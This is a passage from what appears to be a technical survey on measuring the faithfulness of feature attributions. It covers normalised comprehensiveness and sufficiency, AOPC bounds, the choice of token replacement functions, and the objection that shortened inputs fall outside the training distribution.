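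RoBERTa was the most accurate model, yet on five of the six datasets human rationales had lower sufficiency in RoBERTa than in logistic regression or the random forest. The same words can fit one model better than another, but the difference can also arise whatever the words are, because models differ in how far their predicted probability falls when text is removed. Suppose a weak classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.60 on the full text and 0.55 on an empty one. Even a useless rationale then lowers the probability by only about 0.05, so nearly every rationale looks sufficient. In a classifier that goes from 0.98 to 0.50, a useless rationale can lower it by about 0.48. For the same reason, human rationales had very low comprehensiveness in the weaker models, against 0.3 to 0.5 in RoBERTa.

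The effect is clearest when the model's default answer is also its prediction. WikiAttack's annotators marked personal attacks, so they marked nothing in a harmless comment such as "makes sense. have a good one." That empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0. The classifier predicts "no attack" even from empty input, so any text without an attack is enough for that prediction.

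Carton and colleagues correct for this with what they call the null difference, the fall in confidence when the model gets an empty input. With $j$ for the class that model $m$ predicts on the full text $x$, and $\varnothing$ for the empty input, it is

$$N = \max\bigl(0,\; m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j\bigr).$$

They count negative falls as zero in the two tests as well. For a rationale $r$,

$$S(r) = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; m(x)_j - m(r)_j\bigr), \qquad C(r) = \max\bigl(0,\; m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j\bigr).$$

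The normalised scores place these between the worst and best values one would expect from the model:

$$\text{NormSuff}(r) = \frac{S(r) - S(\varnothing)}{1 - S(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(r) = \frac{C(r)}{C(x)}.$$

Here $S(\varnothing)$ is the sufficiency of an empty rationale and $C(x)$ is the comprehensiveness of a rationale that contains the whole text. Both denominators equal $N$, so normalised comprehensiveness is the fall without the rationale divided by $N$. Normalised sufficiency divides the fall with only the rationale by $N$ and subtracts the result from 1. Higher is better for both.

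The 100-token review from the previous section had a probability of 0.95 on the full text and 0.55 on the empty one, so its null difference is 0.40:

| Tokens in the rationale | Comprehensiveness | Normalised | Sufficiency (fall) | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.17 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.825 | 0.05 | 0.875 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 1 (1.35 before clipping) | −0.01 | 1 |
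| 50 | 0.60 | 1 (1.50 before clipping) | −0.02 | 1 |

With 20 tokens removed, the probability drops to 0.41, below the 0.55 for no text, because the complaint about the ending is still there and most of the praise is gone. The ratio is therefore 1.35. Carton and colleagues clip the ratio, replacing any value above 1 with 1 and any value below 0 with 0. Clipping stops a slightly negative sufficiency from beating a perfect zero, but it also creates ties. The 20-token and 50-token rationales now score the same on both tests. A rival attribution would tie with them on comprehensiveness if removing its top 20 tokens left the probability at exactly 0.55, even though it removed less of the praise. A rationale no more informative than an empty text and one that points to the opposite class both score 0 on sufficiency.

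Counting a rise in the model's probability as a fall of zero made little difference to Carton and colleagues' results, but they were averaging over human rationales. It could matter more to a researcher ranking strong attribution methods, because those methods are the most likely to reach the maximum score.

Normalising explained several of the puzzling results. It removed most of the weaker models' advantage on sufficiency. It also showed that the rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty text, which agrees with their low comprehensiveness. On FEVER, removing the evidence had affected "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions. Normalising closed this gap, so the gap came from the model's default answer. On the film reviews and MultiRC, rationales for negative or false verdicts remained more comprehensive than those for positive or true ones, which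 the default answer cannot explain.

An empty rationale always scores 0 on both normalised tests, which is harsh for the harmless comment. The classifier probably predicted "no attack" because nothing in the comment suggested one, and an empty rationale fairly represents that reason. A rationale cannot mark something absent from the text, so it is hard to see how any rationale could score well here.

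The correction also works badly when the null difference is small. Logistic regression on SST often gave its predicted class a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7, and its normalised scores were very high. If a model's probability goes from 0.60 on the full text to 0.55 on no text, a fall of 0.04 gives a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.80. If it goes from 0.98 to 0.50, a fall of 0.24 gives 0.50. When the model is at least as confident in its prediction on no text as on the full text, the null difference is 0 and the normalised scores are undefined. These are the default-answer cases that motivated the correction. Evaluators have to drop such inputs or assign them a value, and either choice changes the average.

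"No text" can be defined in different ways. Carton and colleagues delete the words but keep the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the boundary between two texts. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses the same normalisation for its soft versions of the tests, but feeds the model a sequence of zeros. A model may well respond differently to these two inputs, which would give the same review a different null difference under each definition.

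Normalising does not make a score stable either. Carton and colleagues tracked the normalised scores of human rationales while RoBERTa trained. Accuracy settled after one epoch (one pass through the training data), but comprehensiveness and sufficiency kept changing, most visibly sufficiency on FEVER. On MultiRC, the epoch with the highest comprehensiveness was not the one with the highest accuracy. Most of the shifts were modest, but they could change which of two close models scores higher. The rationales and the architecture were the same throughout, so anyone comparing two models by these scores should know how much each model's score varies between epochs.

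Later researchers have not agreed on a correction. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) normalises as Carton and colleagues do, then divides each score by the score of a random attribution, so values above 1 are better than chance. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) does not normalise, and applies the tests to the logarithm of the answer's probability. On that scale, falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and from 0.02 to 0.01 both count as 0.69, whereas in plain probabilities they count as 0.45 and 0.01. Logarithms also have no lower limit, so a few inputs on which the answer's probability falls close to zero can dominate an average.

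### Fidelity curves

Even a normalised score does not show why a rationale did well or badly. A rationale that consists of the entire text scores perfectly on both tests, however little of the text the model used. Carton and colleagues therefore measured how the scores change as a rationale loses tokens. They removed a random 5% of its tokens, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, repeated each step several times, and plotted the average normalised scores as what they call fidelity curves. A removed token disappears from the model's input in the sufficiency test, which keeps only the rationale, but returns to the input in the comprehensiveness test.

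The two toy models show how to read the curves. Start with the rationale "superb, gripping", which scores 1 on both normalised tests in both models, and take out one word. In the either-word model, the remaining word is still enough, so sufficiency stays at 1. The word that went back into the text is also enough, so comprehensiveness drops to 0. In the both-words model, one word is useless to the model wherever it is, so sufficiency drops to 0 and comprehensiveness stays at 1. Padding a rationale with words the model ignores flattens both curves, since most random removals then take out padding. The full scheme is:

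| Words in the rationale | Sufficiency curve | Comprehensiveness curve |
|---|---|---|
| Few, and each contributes by itself | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Redundant: any of several is enough | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Mostly irrelevant | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Interdependent: they work only together | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

With RoBERTa, the human rationales for film reviews, SST and WikiAttack followed the redundant pattern, which is plausible for texts that repeat their praise or abuse. The rationales for e-SNLI were interdependent. Those for MultiRC, where an annotator marks two to four sentences that a reader has to combine, were mostly interdependent too. On FEVER, both curves fell fast. The paper attributes this to irrelevant words, but under its own scheme the pattern means that each word contributed.

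Carton and colleagues acknowledge that six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the annotators' instructions. MultiRC and FEVER rationales are also whole sentences or passages, and removing random words from a sentence makes it ungrammatical. Some of the fast fall in sufficiency on these datasets may come from the ungrammatical text rather than from dependence between the marked words.

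The same experiments compared sufficiency with accuracy. MultiRC and SST had almost the same unnormalised sufficiency, about 0.85, but when RoBERTa received only the human rationales, it became more accurate on MultiRC and less accurate on SST. Carton and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on changes in probability alone. The MultiRC score may still be right as a measure of faithfulness. If the model does better without the rest of the passage, that text was influencing it, and the rationale leaves that influence out.

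### The highest and lowest reachable scores

The null difference measures how far a model's confidence falls when all the input words are removed. It does not measure how quickly confidence can fall as words are removed, which affects any score averaged over several rationale lengths. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the highest and lowest possible averages depend on how the model works.

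Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both be computed by removing features one at a time until none are left and averaging the fall in the model's output over all the steps. This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), and the two scores differ only in the order of removal. Comprehensiveness starts with the feature that has the highest attribution score, while sufficiency starts with the lowest, so that the top-ranked features stay in longest. The highest AOPC that any order can reach is therefore the best possible comprehensiveness, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency.

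Four small models illustrate the problem. Each takes four features that are either present (1) or absent (0).

| Output of the model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

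The weights are the correct attributions for the two additive models $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ and $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$. Removing the first model's features from the largest weight down lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. For the second model, the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. The explanations are equally faithful, and the scores differ only because the first model relies on more features.

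The "or" and "and" models extend the either-word and both-words models to two pairs. The best possible comprehensiveness for the "or" model, 0.60, is lower than the worst possible for the "and" model, 0.65, so a researcher who compared their scores would conclude that the "and" model has the more faithful explanations, whatever the explanations were. Normalising by the null difference would not help, because all four models output 1 when every feature is present and 0 when none is.

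Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest AOPC}}{\text{highest AOPC} - \text{lowest AOPC}}$$

Every score now runs from 0 to 1. Unlike in Carton and colleagues' version, lower remains better for sufficiency.

A perfect normalised score means that no order of removal scores higher on the test, which doesn't quite mean that the explanation is correct. In both the "or" model and the "and" model, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable, and so are $x_3$ and $x_4$. A reasonable attribution would be 0.35 for each of the first pair and 0.15 for each of the second. If ties go to the lower-numbered feature, the features are removed in numerical order. The "or" model then has an AOPC of 0.60 and a normalised comprehensiveness of 1. In the "and" model, the falls are 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.85,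 and the normalised score is only 0.73. Removing one feature from each pair first would score higher, even though that puts $x_3$ ahead of the more important $x_2$. Rescaling gives the two models the same range of scores, but the same attribution can still score differently on each.

### What normalised AOPC changed, and its cost

Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods and twelve public classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. On very short Yelp reviews, they could try every order of removing tokens. The highest reachable AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

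Trying every order takes $N!$ runs for a text of $N$ features, or about 479 million for twelve words. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues estimate the highest and lowest possible AOPC with two separate beam searches. Each search tries every feature as the first to remove, keeps the $B$ best choices, tries every possible next feature for each of these, and again keeps the best $B$, until it has ordered all the features. Beam search suits the two tests because, as Zhou and Shah (2022) had shown in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, the scores depend only on the ranking of the features and add up step by step. A beam search can miss the true extremes, so Edin and colleagues double $B$ until the estimates stop changing. On the short texts, the beam search and the exhaustive search gave almost identical rankings of the explanations.

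They then compared rankings before and after normalisation, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Attribution methods, comprehensiveness | Attribution methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
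| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The order of the attribution methods within a model changed little. It cannot change on a single input, because the same rescaling applies to every method's score. Only averaging over inputs with different limits can change it. The order of the models changed much more, especially on sufficiency for the three sentiment datasets (Yelp, SST-2 and IMDB) and on comprehensiveness for AG-News, a collection of news articles. AG-News had only three classifiers, though, so a single swap would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

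Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On Yelp, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model violates the simplifying assumptions behind attribution methods, such as features contributing independently, but they did not test this.

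Edin and colleagues recommend normalising scores whenever a study compares models, even models with the same architecture that differ only in their random starting values. They found eleven published studies that compared unnormalised scores across models, some of which did so to argue that a training method makes models easier to interpret. They did not rerun these studies, so their results cast doubt on the conclusions but do not overturn them.

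The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Plain AOPC takes $N$ runs of the model per text, while the beam search takes on the order of $BN^2$. With $B = 5$, BERT took about a minute on an A100 graphics processor for a text of 100 features and about ten minutes for one of 512 tokens. AG-News needed $B = 1{,}000$, so a typical 37-word article takes about as much computation as a 512-token text does with $B = 5$. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in these articles affect the prediction only when several are removed together, and that a narrow search misses these combinations. The limits are the same for every attribution method, so researchers need to compute them only once for each model and text. But the running time grows in proportion to the size of the model, so a model of seven billion parameters would take more than ten hours to process one 512-token text on the same hardware.

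## How tokens are removed and how much the choice matters

Both tests need the model's confidence on a text without certain words, but a neural network has no standard way to receive such a text. It takes in a sequence of vectors, one per token, and there is no vector that simply means "nothing here". A researcher therefore has to choose a replacement function, the rule for what stands in place of a removed token. With that choice written out, sufficiency is

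$$m(x)_j - m(\text{Replace}(x, r))_j,$$

where Replace keeps the rationale $r$ and applies the rule to every other token. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the distortion that a stand-in causes "missingness bias". In its medical example, covering irrelevant parts of a scan changes the model's prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

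### Five ways to remove one word

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five replacement functions. The table shows each one applied to the word "not" in "The ending is not dull".

| Replacement | What the model processes | Positions | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | The ending is dull | "dull" moves from fifth to fourth | The text is shorter and may be ungrammatical |
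| Insert a mask token | The ending is (mask) dull | Unchanged | The text contains a symbol that ordinary text lacks |
| Zero the token's vector | The ending is (zeros) dull | Unchanged | Other tokens can still attend to the slot |
| Block attention to it | The ending is (gap) dull | Unchanged | The other attention weights grow |
| Average over substitutes | The ending is very / so / not dull | Unchanged | New words bring new information |

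ERASER's formulas use deletion. Deleting "not" from "The ending is not dull" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the probability of "positive" should fall sharply. Deleting "dull" would leave "The ending is not", a fragment that a classifier has rarely seen. Deletion also changes the position of every later token, and Transformers use position when they compute attention. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) shows an example in which deleting a token disturbed the attention among the remaining tokens more than replacing it with the unknown-word token did.

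The mask token keeps the other tokens in their positions, but it is not neutral for BERT, which learned to guess the hidden word in pretraining. If the model can infer the missing word from the context, masking it lowers confidence too little. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* therefore prefers the unknown-word token.

Zeroing removes the numbers that represent the word and leaves its slot in place. BERT adds a position vector to each word vector, so the slot is not even empty if the code zeroes only the word vector. (The soft variants of the two tests zero only part of each vector.)

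Hase and colleagues block attention to a removed token by setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1, as the supplement to their paper explains. If a layer gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. No other token can then attend to the blocked one, but the gap in the position numbers remains.

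Averaging over substitutes, or marginalising, treats the removed word as unknown. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) uses it to compute attributions for text classifiers. A language model proposes words for the gap, the classifier processes each completed text $\tilde{x}$, and the results are weighted by how likely each completion is:

$$p(y \mid x \text{ without the token}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}} p(y \mid \tilde{x})\, p(\tilde{x} \mid \text{remaining text}).$$

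Suppose the classifier gives "The ending is not dull" a 0.90 probability of being positive and "The ending is dull" 0.08 (all figures are invented). With deletion, the comprehensiveness of "not" is 0.82. Now suppose the language model fills the gap with "very" with probability 0.40, "not" with 0.35 and "so" with 0.25, and the classifier gives the three completed sentences 0.04, 0.90 and 0.10. The weighted average is 0.356, so comprehensiveness falls to 0.544. Much of the drop occurs because the language model often puts back "not", the word the test was supposed to remove.

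### The comparison by accuracy

Hase and colleagues tested which replacement produces inputs that are least unfamiliar to the model. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, with different random seeds, on SNLI (the same task as e-SNLI) and on SST-2 (film reviews). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Since they removed the same tokens under every replacement function, they attributed any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered text was.

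Blocking attention and inserting mask tokens did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best function by up to 1.61 points for BERT and up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa, and the margins on SST-2 were between these. On SST-2, zero vectors scored up to 10.45 points below mask tokens for BERT, and deletion scored up to 4.72 points below blocked attention for RoBERTa. Averaging over substitutes regularly scored more than 10 points below the best function. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend blocking attention or inserting mask tokens for models with ordinary training. The differences almost vanish if the model has also trained on texts with tokens removed. This remedy is part of the wider dispute over unfamiliar inputs.

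The result for averaging is less secure than the others. For the other four functions, the researchers drew ten random sets of tokens to remove from each text and took the majority vote of the predictions. Averaging was over ten times slower, so they used only one set for it. When 80% of the tokens are removed, one set leaves a fifth of the text visible, but about 89% of the text is visible in at least one of ten independent sets. A vote over ten predictions would probably be more accurate than a single prediction even if the replacement function were no better.

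Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how familiar the altered text is to the model, because it falls when evidence disappears. "The ending is dull" is a familiar sentence, but a classifier that labels it negative is counted as wrong if the original text was labeled positive. Removing the same tokens controls for this only if every function removes the same information and adds none. Functions that keep the positions may also preserve clues that deletion destroys, such as the length of the text or the distance between two surviving words. High accuracy can therefore mean either that the altered text is familiar to the model or that the removal was incomplete, and a comprehensiveness test needs complete removal.

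### Baseline dependence in image classifiers

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers in *Back to the Baseline* and measured familiarity and the removal of information separately. They call the replacement pixels a baseline. Their deletion test works like Samek and colleagues' test of heat maps, but it sums the model's output after each step instead of the fall in output, so a low total is good. This is close to comprehensiveness averaged over many rationale lengths. Their insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels and restores the highest-ranked original pixels first. It resembles sufficiency, except that a high total is good.

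Picard and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement value matters even in a transparent linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing $x_i$ with $c_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - c_i)$, so the best order of removal depends on $c_i$. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 1 and values 1 and 4. Replacing each with zero lowers the output by 3 and 4 respectively, so the second feature should be removed first. If each is instead replaced with its average, say 0 and 2, the drops are 3 and 2, and the order reverses.

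Picard and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, ranking features by $w_i x_i$ gets the best deletion score when removed features are replaced with zero. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion (the image version of leaving one word out) all produce this ranking there. In a second proof, they conclude that ranking by $w_i$ alone, as plain gradients do, is best when random noise between 0 and 1 is added to the feature instead, but they have the sign wrong. Such noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, and the lowest total comes from starting with the *smallest* weight. Their main point still holds, since the best order changes with the replacement.

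Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using 11 replacements for the missing pixels, including black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods under deletion changed greatly with the replacement. Under insertion it was much more stable for the ResNet50, though less so for a Vision Transformer. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Most of the deletion score came from more familiar images. Picard and colleagues suspect that the attributions with the best insertion scores are mainly those that make a strange image look normal soonest, and that this is why the insertion ranking is stable.

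None of the usual replacements both removed information and kept images familiar. Those that lowered the model's outputs most also produced the least familiar images. The ResNet50 confidently classified most images that contained only the replacement. Symmetric relevance gain, which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, did not stabilise the rankings either.

Their remedy is a separate replacement image for each model. An optimiser searches for a natural-looking image that brings all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer receives almost no evidence. This image gave a better trade-off than the 11 others, but there is no ground truth to show whether the rankings it produces are correct.

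Some of this carries over to text. The argument about linear models applies wherever a model represents words as vectors, but not to a simple classifier that records each word as present (1) or absent (0), because zero then means the word is absent. Picard and colleagues' warning about generated replacements carries over well. They describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. An image generator asked to fill in the snow will add more snow, just as a language model asked to complete "a complete waste of" will supply "time". The numbers and the ranking of replacements do not carry over, since researchers can delete words and close the gap but cannot do the same with pixels in a picture. Picard and colleagues also did not test their remedy on text.

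### Rankings that reverse on text

The most direct evidence for language models comes from Basu and Chakraborty's *ICE* (2026). They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, keeping the 20% of tokens ranked highest by attention or gradients. They either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding tokens that gave away a label. Their score is Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency without the clipping. For each text, they also scored 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. They report the win rate, which is the percentage of these sets that scored worse than the explanation.

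| Model and dataset | Attribution | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, tokens from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Gradients | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | Attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention is slightly ahead of gradients when tokens are deleted, but 41 points behind and worse than chance when they are replaced with tokens from other texts. The order also reversed in a smaller check of GPT-2 on SST-2, where attention scored 59.8 and gradients 52.8 with deletion, but 12.9 and 22.0 with unknown-word tokens. This second reversal means little, because both attributions did far worse than random choices with those tokens.

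Such large gaps were unusual. On short texts, the median difference between the two replacements was 1.7 points. The choice of replacement changed whether attention met Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts, but the other replacement did so for most models on the long IMDB reviews.

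Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, ran a test closer to comprehensiveness. They replaced each attribution method's top 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, until the predicted label changed, and ranked the methods by how few tokens had to be replaced. They tried seven replacements: deletion, unknown-word tokens, mask tokens, blocked attention, and three language models that rewrote the chosen words to fit another label. For Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the task, all seven gave similar rankings. For the general instruction-following version, the three rewriting models agreed with one another, but the rankings from the other replacements correlated poorly.

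They also measured unfamiliarity more directly than Hase and colleagues had. They counted an altered text as unfamiliar if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original texts. For the instruction-following Gemma on SST-2, 93–99% of texts with mask tokens and 63–81% of those with blocked attention were unfamiliar, depending on the attribution method. Mask tokens were thus among the worst choices for a model that had learned only to predict the next token, though they were among the best for BERT. Only 1–11% of the rewritten texts were unfamiliar. But a rewriting model that aims for the opposite label adds evidence against the original prediction, so the test no longer measures the effect of a word's absence alone.

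*SyntaxShap* (2024), in contrast, found that the relative order of the attribution methods stayed the same whether it blocked attention to the removed tokens or replaced them with random tokens from the vocabulary. It tested only these two replacements, on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with sentences of at most 15 tokens. These studies show that the choice of replacement can reverse a ranking on text but often does not. It is still unclear how often the choice would reverse a ranking by ERASER's comprehensiveness, because Basu and Chakraborty's token-level score is a form of sufficiency and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted changed labels.

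The replacement can also favour particular methods. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that substituting a padding token favours attributions that pick words far from that token in meaning. Integrated gradients also needs a reference input, which is chosen separately from the test's replacement. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), a reference made of mask tokens gave the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency of four options, and a zero reference was among the best. A method whose reference matches the test's replacement may have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

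### Current practice with large language models

Researchers have not settled on one way to replace removed tokens in tests of large language models. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, block attention to the removed tokens when they test attributions for Llama 3.1-8B, so that no later step can use them. They chose this over deletion because deletion shifts the positions of the remaining tokens and requires tokenizing the text again. They remove at most 20% of the context and report symmetric relevance gain, the combined score that Picard and colleagues found to depend on the choice of replacement in images.

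*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains models that process images and text together, replaces words of the question with padding tokens and blurs parts of the image. It leaves the chat template and the model's generated reasoning unchanged. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses mask tokens, which differ by model. Attribution methods that remove text to compute their scores also differ in what they replace it with. The methods compared in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) include one that replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens and another that uses words predicted by RoBERTa.

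Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, return to averaging, without a second model to propose the words. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with position } \mu \text{ unknown})}.$$

The denominator is an average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. The model predicts each token only from the ones before it, so it doesn't give these weights directly. Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compute them from the probabilities the model assigns to whole prompts. This avoids replacing the removed token with an arbitrary placeholder, but the model can still infer that token from its context.

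### What a report of the scores must state

Because these choices can change both the scores and the rankings, "we removed the top 20% of tokens" is not enough for anyone to repeat an experiment. A paper needs to state:

- the replacement function, including the exact token or vector, whether positions stay fixed, and, for averaging, which model proposes the substitutes and how many it draws;
- which parts of the input are never removed, such as special tokens, instructions or the question (Hase and colleagues always keep the question in tasks that pair one with a document);
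- whether the unit of removal is a token, a word or a sentence, and where long texts are cut off;
- the rationale lengths, the rounding rule and the formula for the average;
- the output that the score tracks, whether it is a probability or a logarithm, and what counts as an empty input if the score is normalised;
- any reference input or replacement that the attribution method itself uses;
- the scores of random rationales of the same length under the same replacement.

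Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two replacements and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. For a BERT classifier, deletion and blocked attention would be a sensible pair, since deletion closes the gap left by the removed tokens and blocked attention preserves it. Neither requires a second model, and each adds only one classifier run per text and rationale length.

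## The objection that shortened inputs are unlike the training data

Whatever takes the place of removed words, the model ends up with a text unlike those it learned from. A classifier that has trained on whole film reviews may get "superb" followed by 99 mask tokens in a sufficiency test. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the best-known version of the objection that follows from this. They studied image classifiers, but their argument also applies to text:

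1. A trained model is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data.
2. Removing features produces inputs that don't resemble the training data.
3. On such inputs, performance can fall even if the removed features told the model nothing useful.
4. The test records the fall but not its cause.

A large fall may therefore mean that the explanation found the right features, or only that the model was confused by a strange input.

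Hooker and colleagues provided evidence for the third premise using the image classifier ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photo collection. The classifier was right on 76.68% of intact pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. New copies of the network, trained on pictures damaged the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

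Hooker and colleagues also built a small dataset in which they knew which features were informative. Each example had 16 features, but only four carried a signal about the label. All 16 also contained a shared noise term, in different proportions, that was about ten times as strong as the signal. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. A fixed linear model lost accuracy quickly, so this order scored well on the test. Models retrained at each step lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone.

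This second experiment is less convincing, because the fixed model probably did rely on the uninformative features. Suppose, in a simpler case, that there are two features, $x_1 = z/10 + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where the label is the sign of $z$ and $\eta$ is noise. Although $x_2$ alone contains no information about the label, a model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ cancels the noise and is always right. If $x_2$ is set to zero, the same model is right only about 53% of the time. A ranking that puts $x_2$ first is therefore not wrong about this model, though it is a poor guide to where the signal is. In the 16-feature dataset, the retrained models could do without the uninformative features because the four informative ones contain the noise in different proportions, so the models could cancel it using those four alone.

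### The fixed model and the reader's expectations

Hase and colleagues reply similarly to Hooker and colleagues. They argue that when a single trained model becomes less confident after certain features are replaced, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. The model might have answered differently if it had been trained on such inputs, but it would then have been a different model.

Hase and colleagues still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, for another reason. When people read that a word was important, they expect to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence, rather than to see a score that reflects the random seed or the model's prior. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and the prior is the set of tendencies the model has before it learns from the data. Training largely shapes the model's behaviour on familiar inputs,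 but the seed and the prior have more influence on inputs unlike any in training. Hase and colleagues call the resulting scores socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

Their example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with the mask token. Each text has only one word, so the altered input is always a single mask token. That input never appeared in the classifier's training data, so the classifier can't have learned what to predict for it.

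Suppose two training runs with different seeds produce models that both classify "superb" as positive and "dreadful" as negative, each with probability 0.98. For the mask token alone, the first model gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. In the first model, both words have a comprehensiveness of 0.48. In the second, "superb" has a comprehensiveness of 0.08 and "dreadful" 0.88. A reader would conclude that the second model relies far more on "dreadful", although the two models give the same predictions for both words.

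This is a better argument than the one about ambiguous causes because it doesn't require asking what a different model would have done. But Hase and colleagues acknowledge that seeds also affect predictions on familiar inputs, so the difference is one of degree, and they leave open how much these factors influence explanations in practice. The argument also depends on what the reader wants to know, since a score that measures how a classifier reacts to text fragments doesn't mislead someone who only wants to predict that reaction.

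### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers compute an attribution for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked 10% of each image's pixels. They then train models from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. The more accuracy falls, compared with removing random pixels, the better the attribution. On three image collections, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine 15 noisy estimates, did far better.

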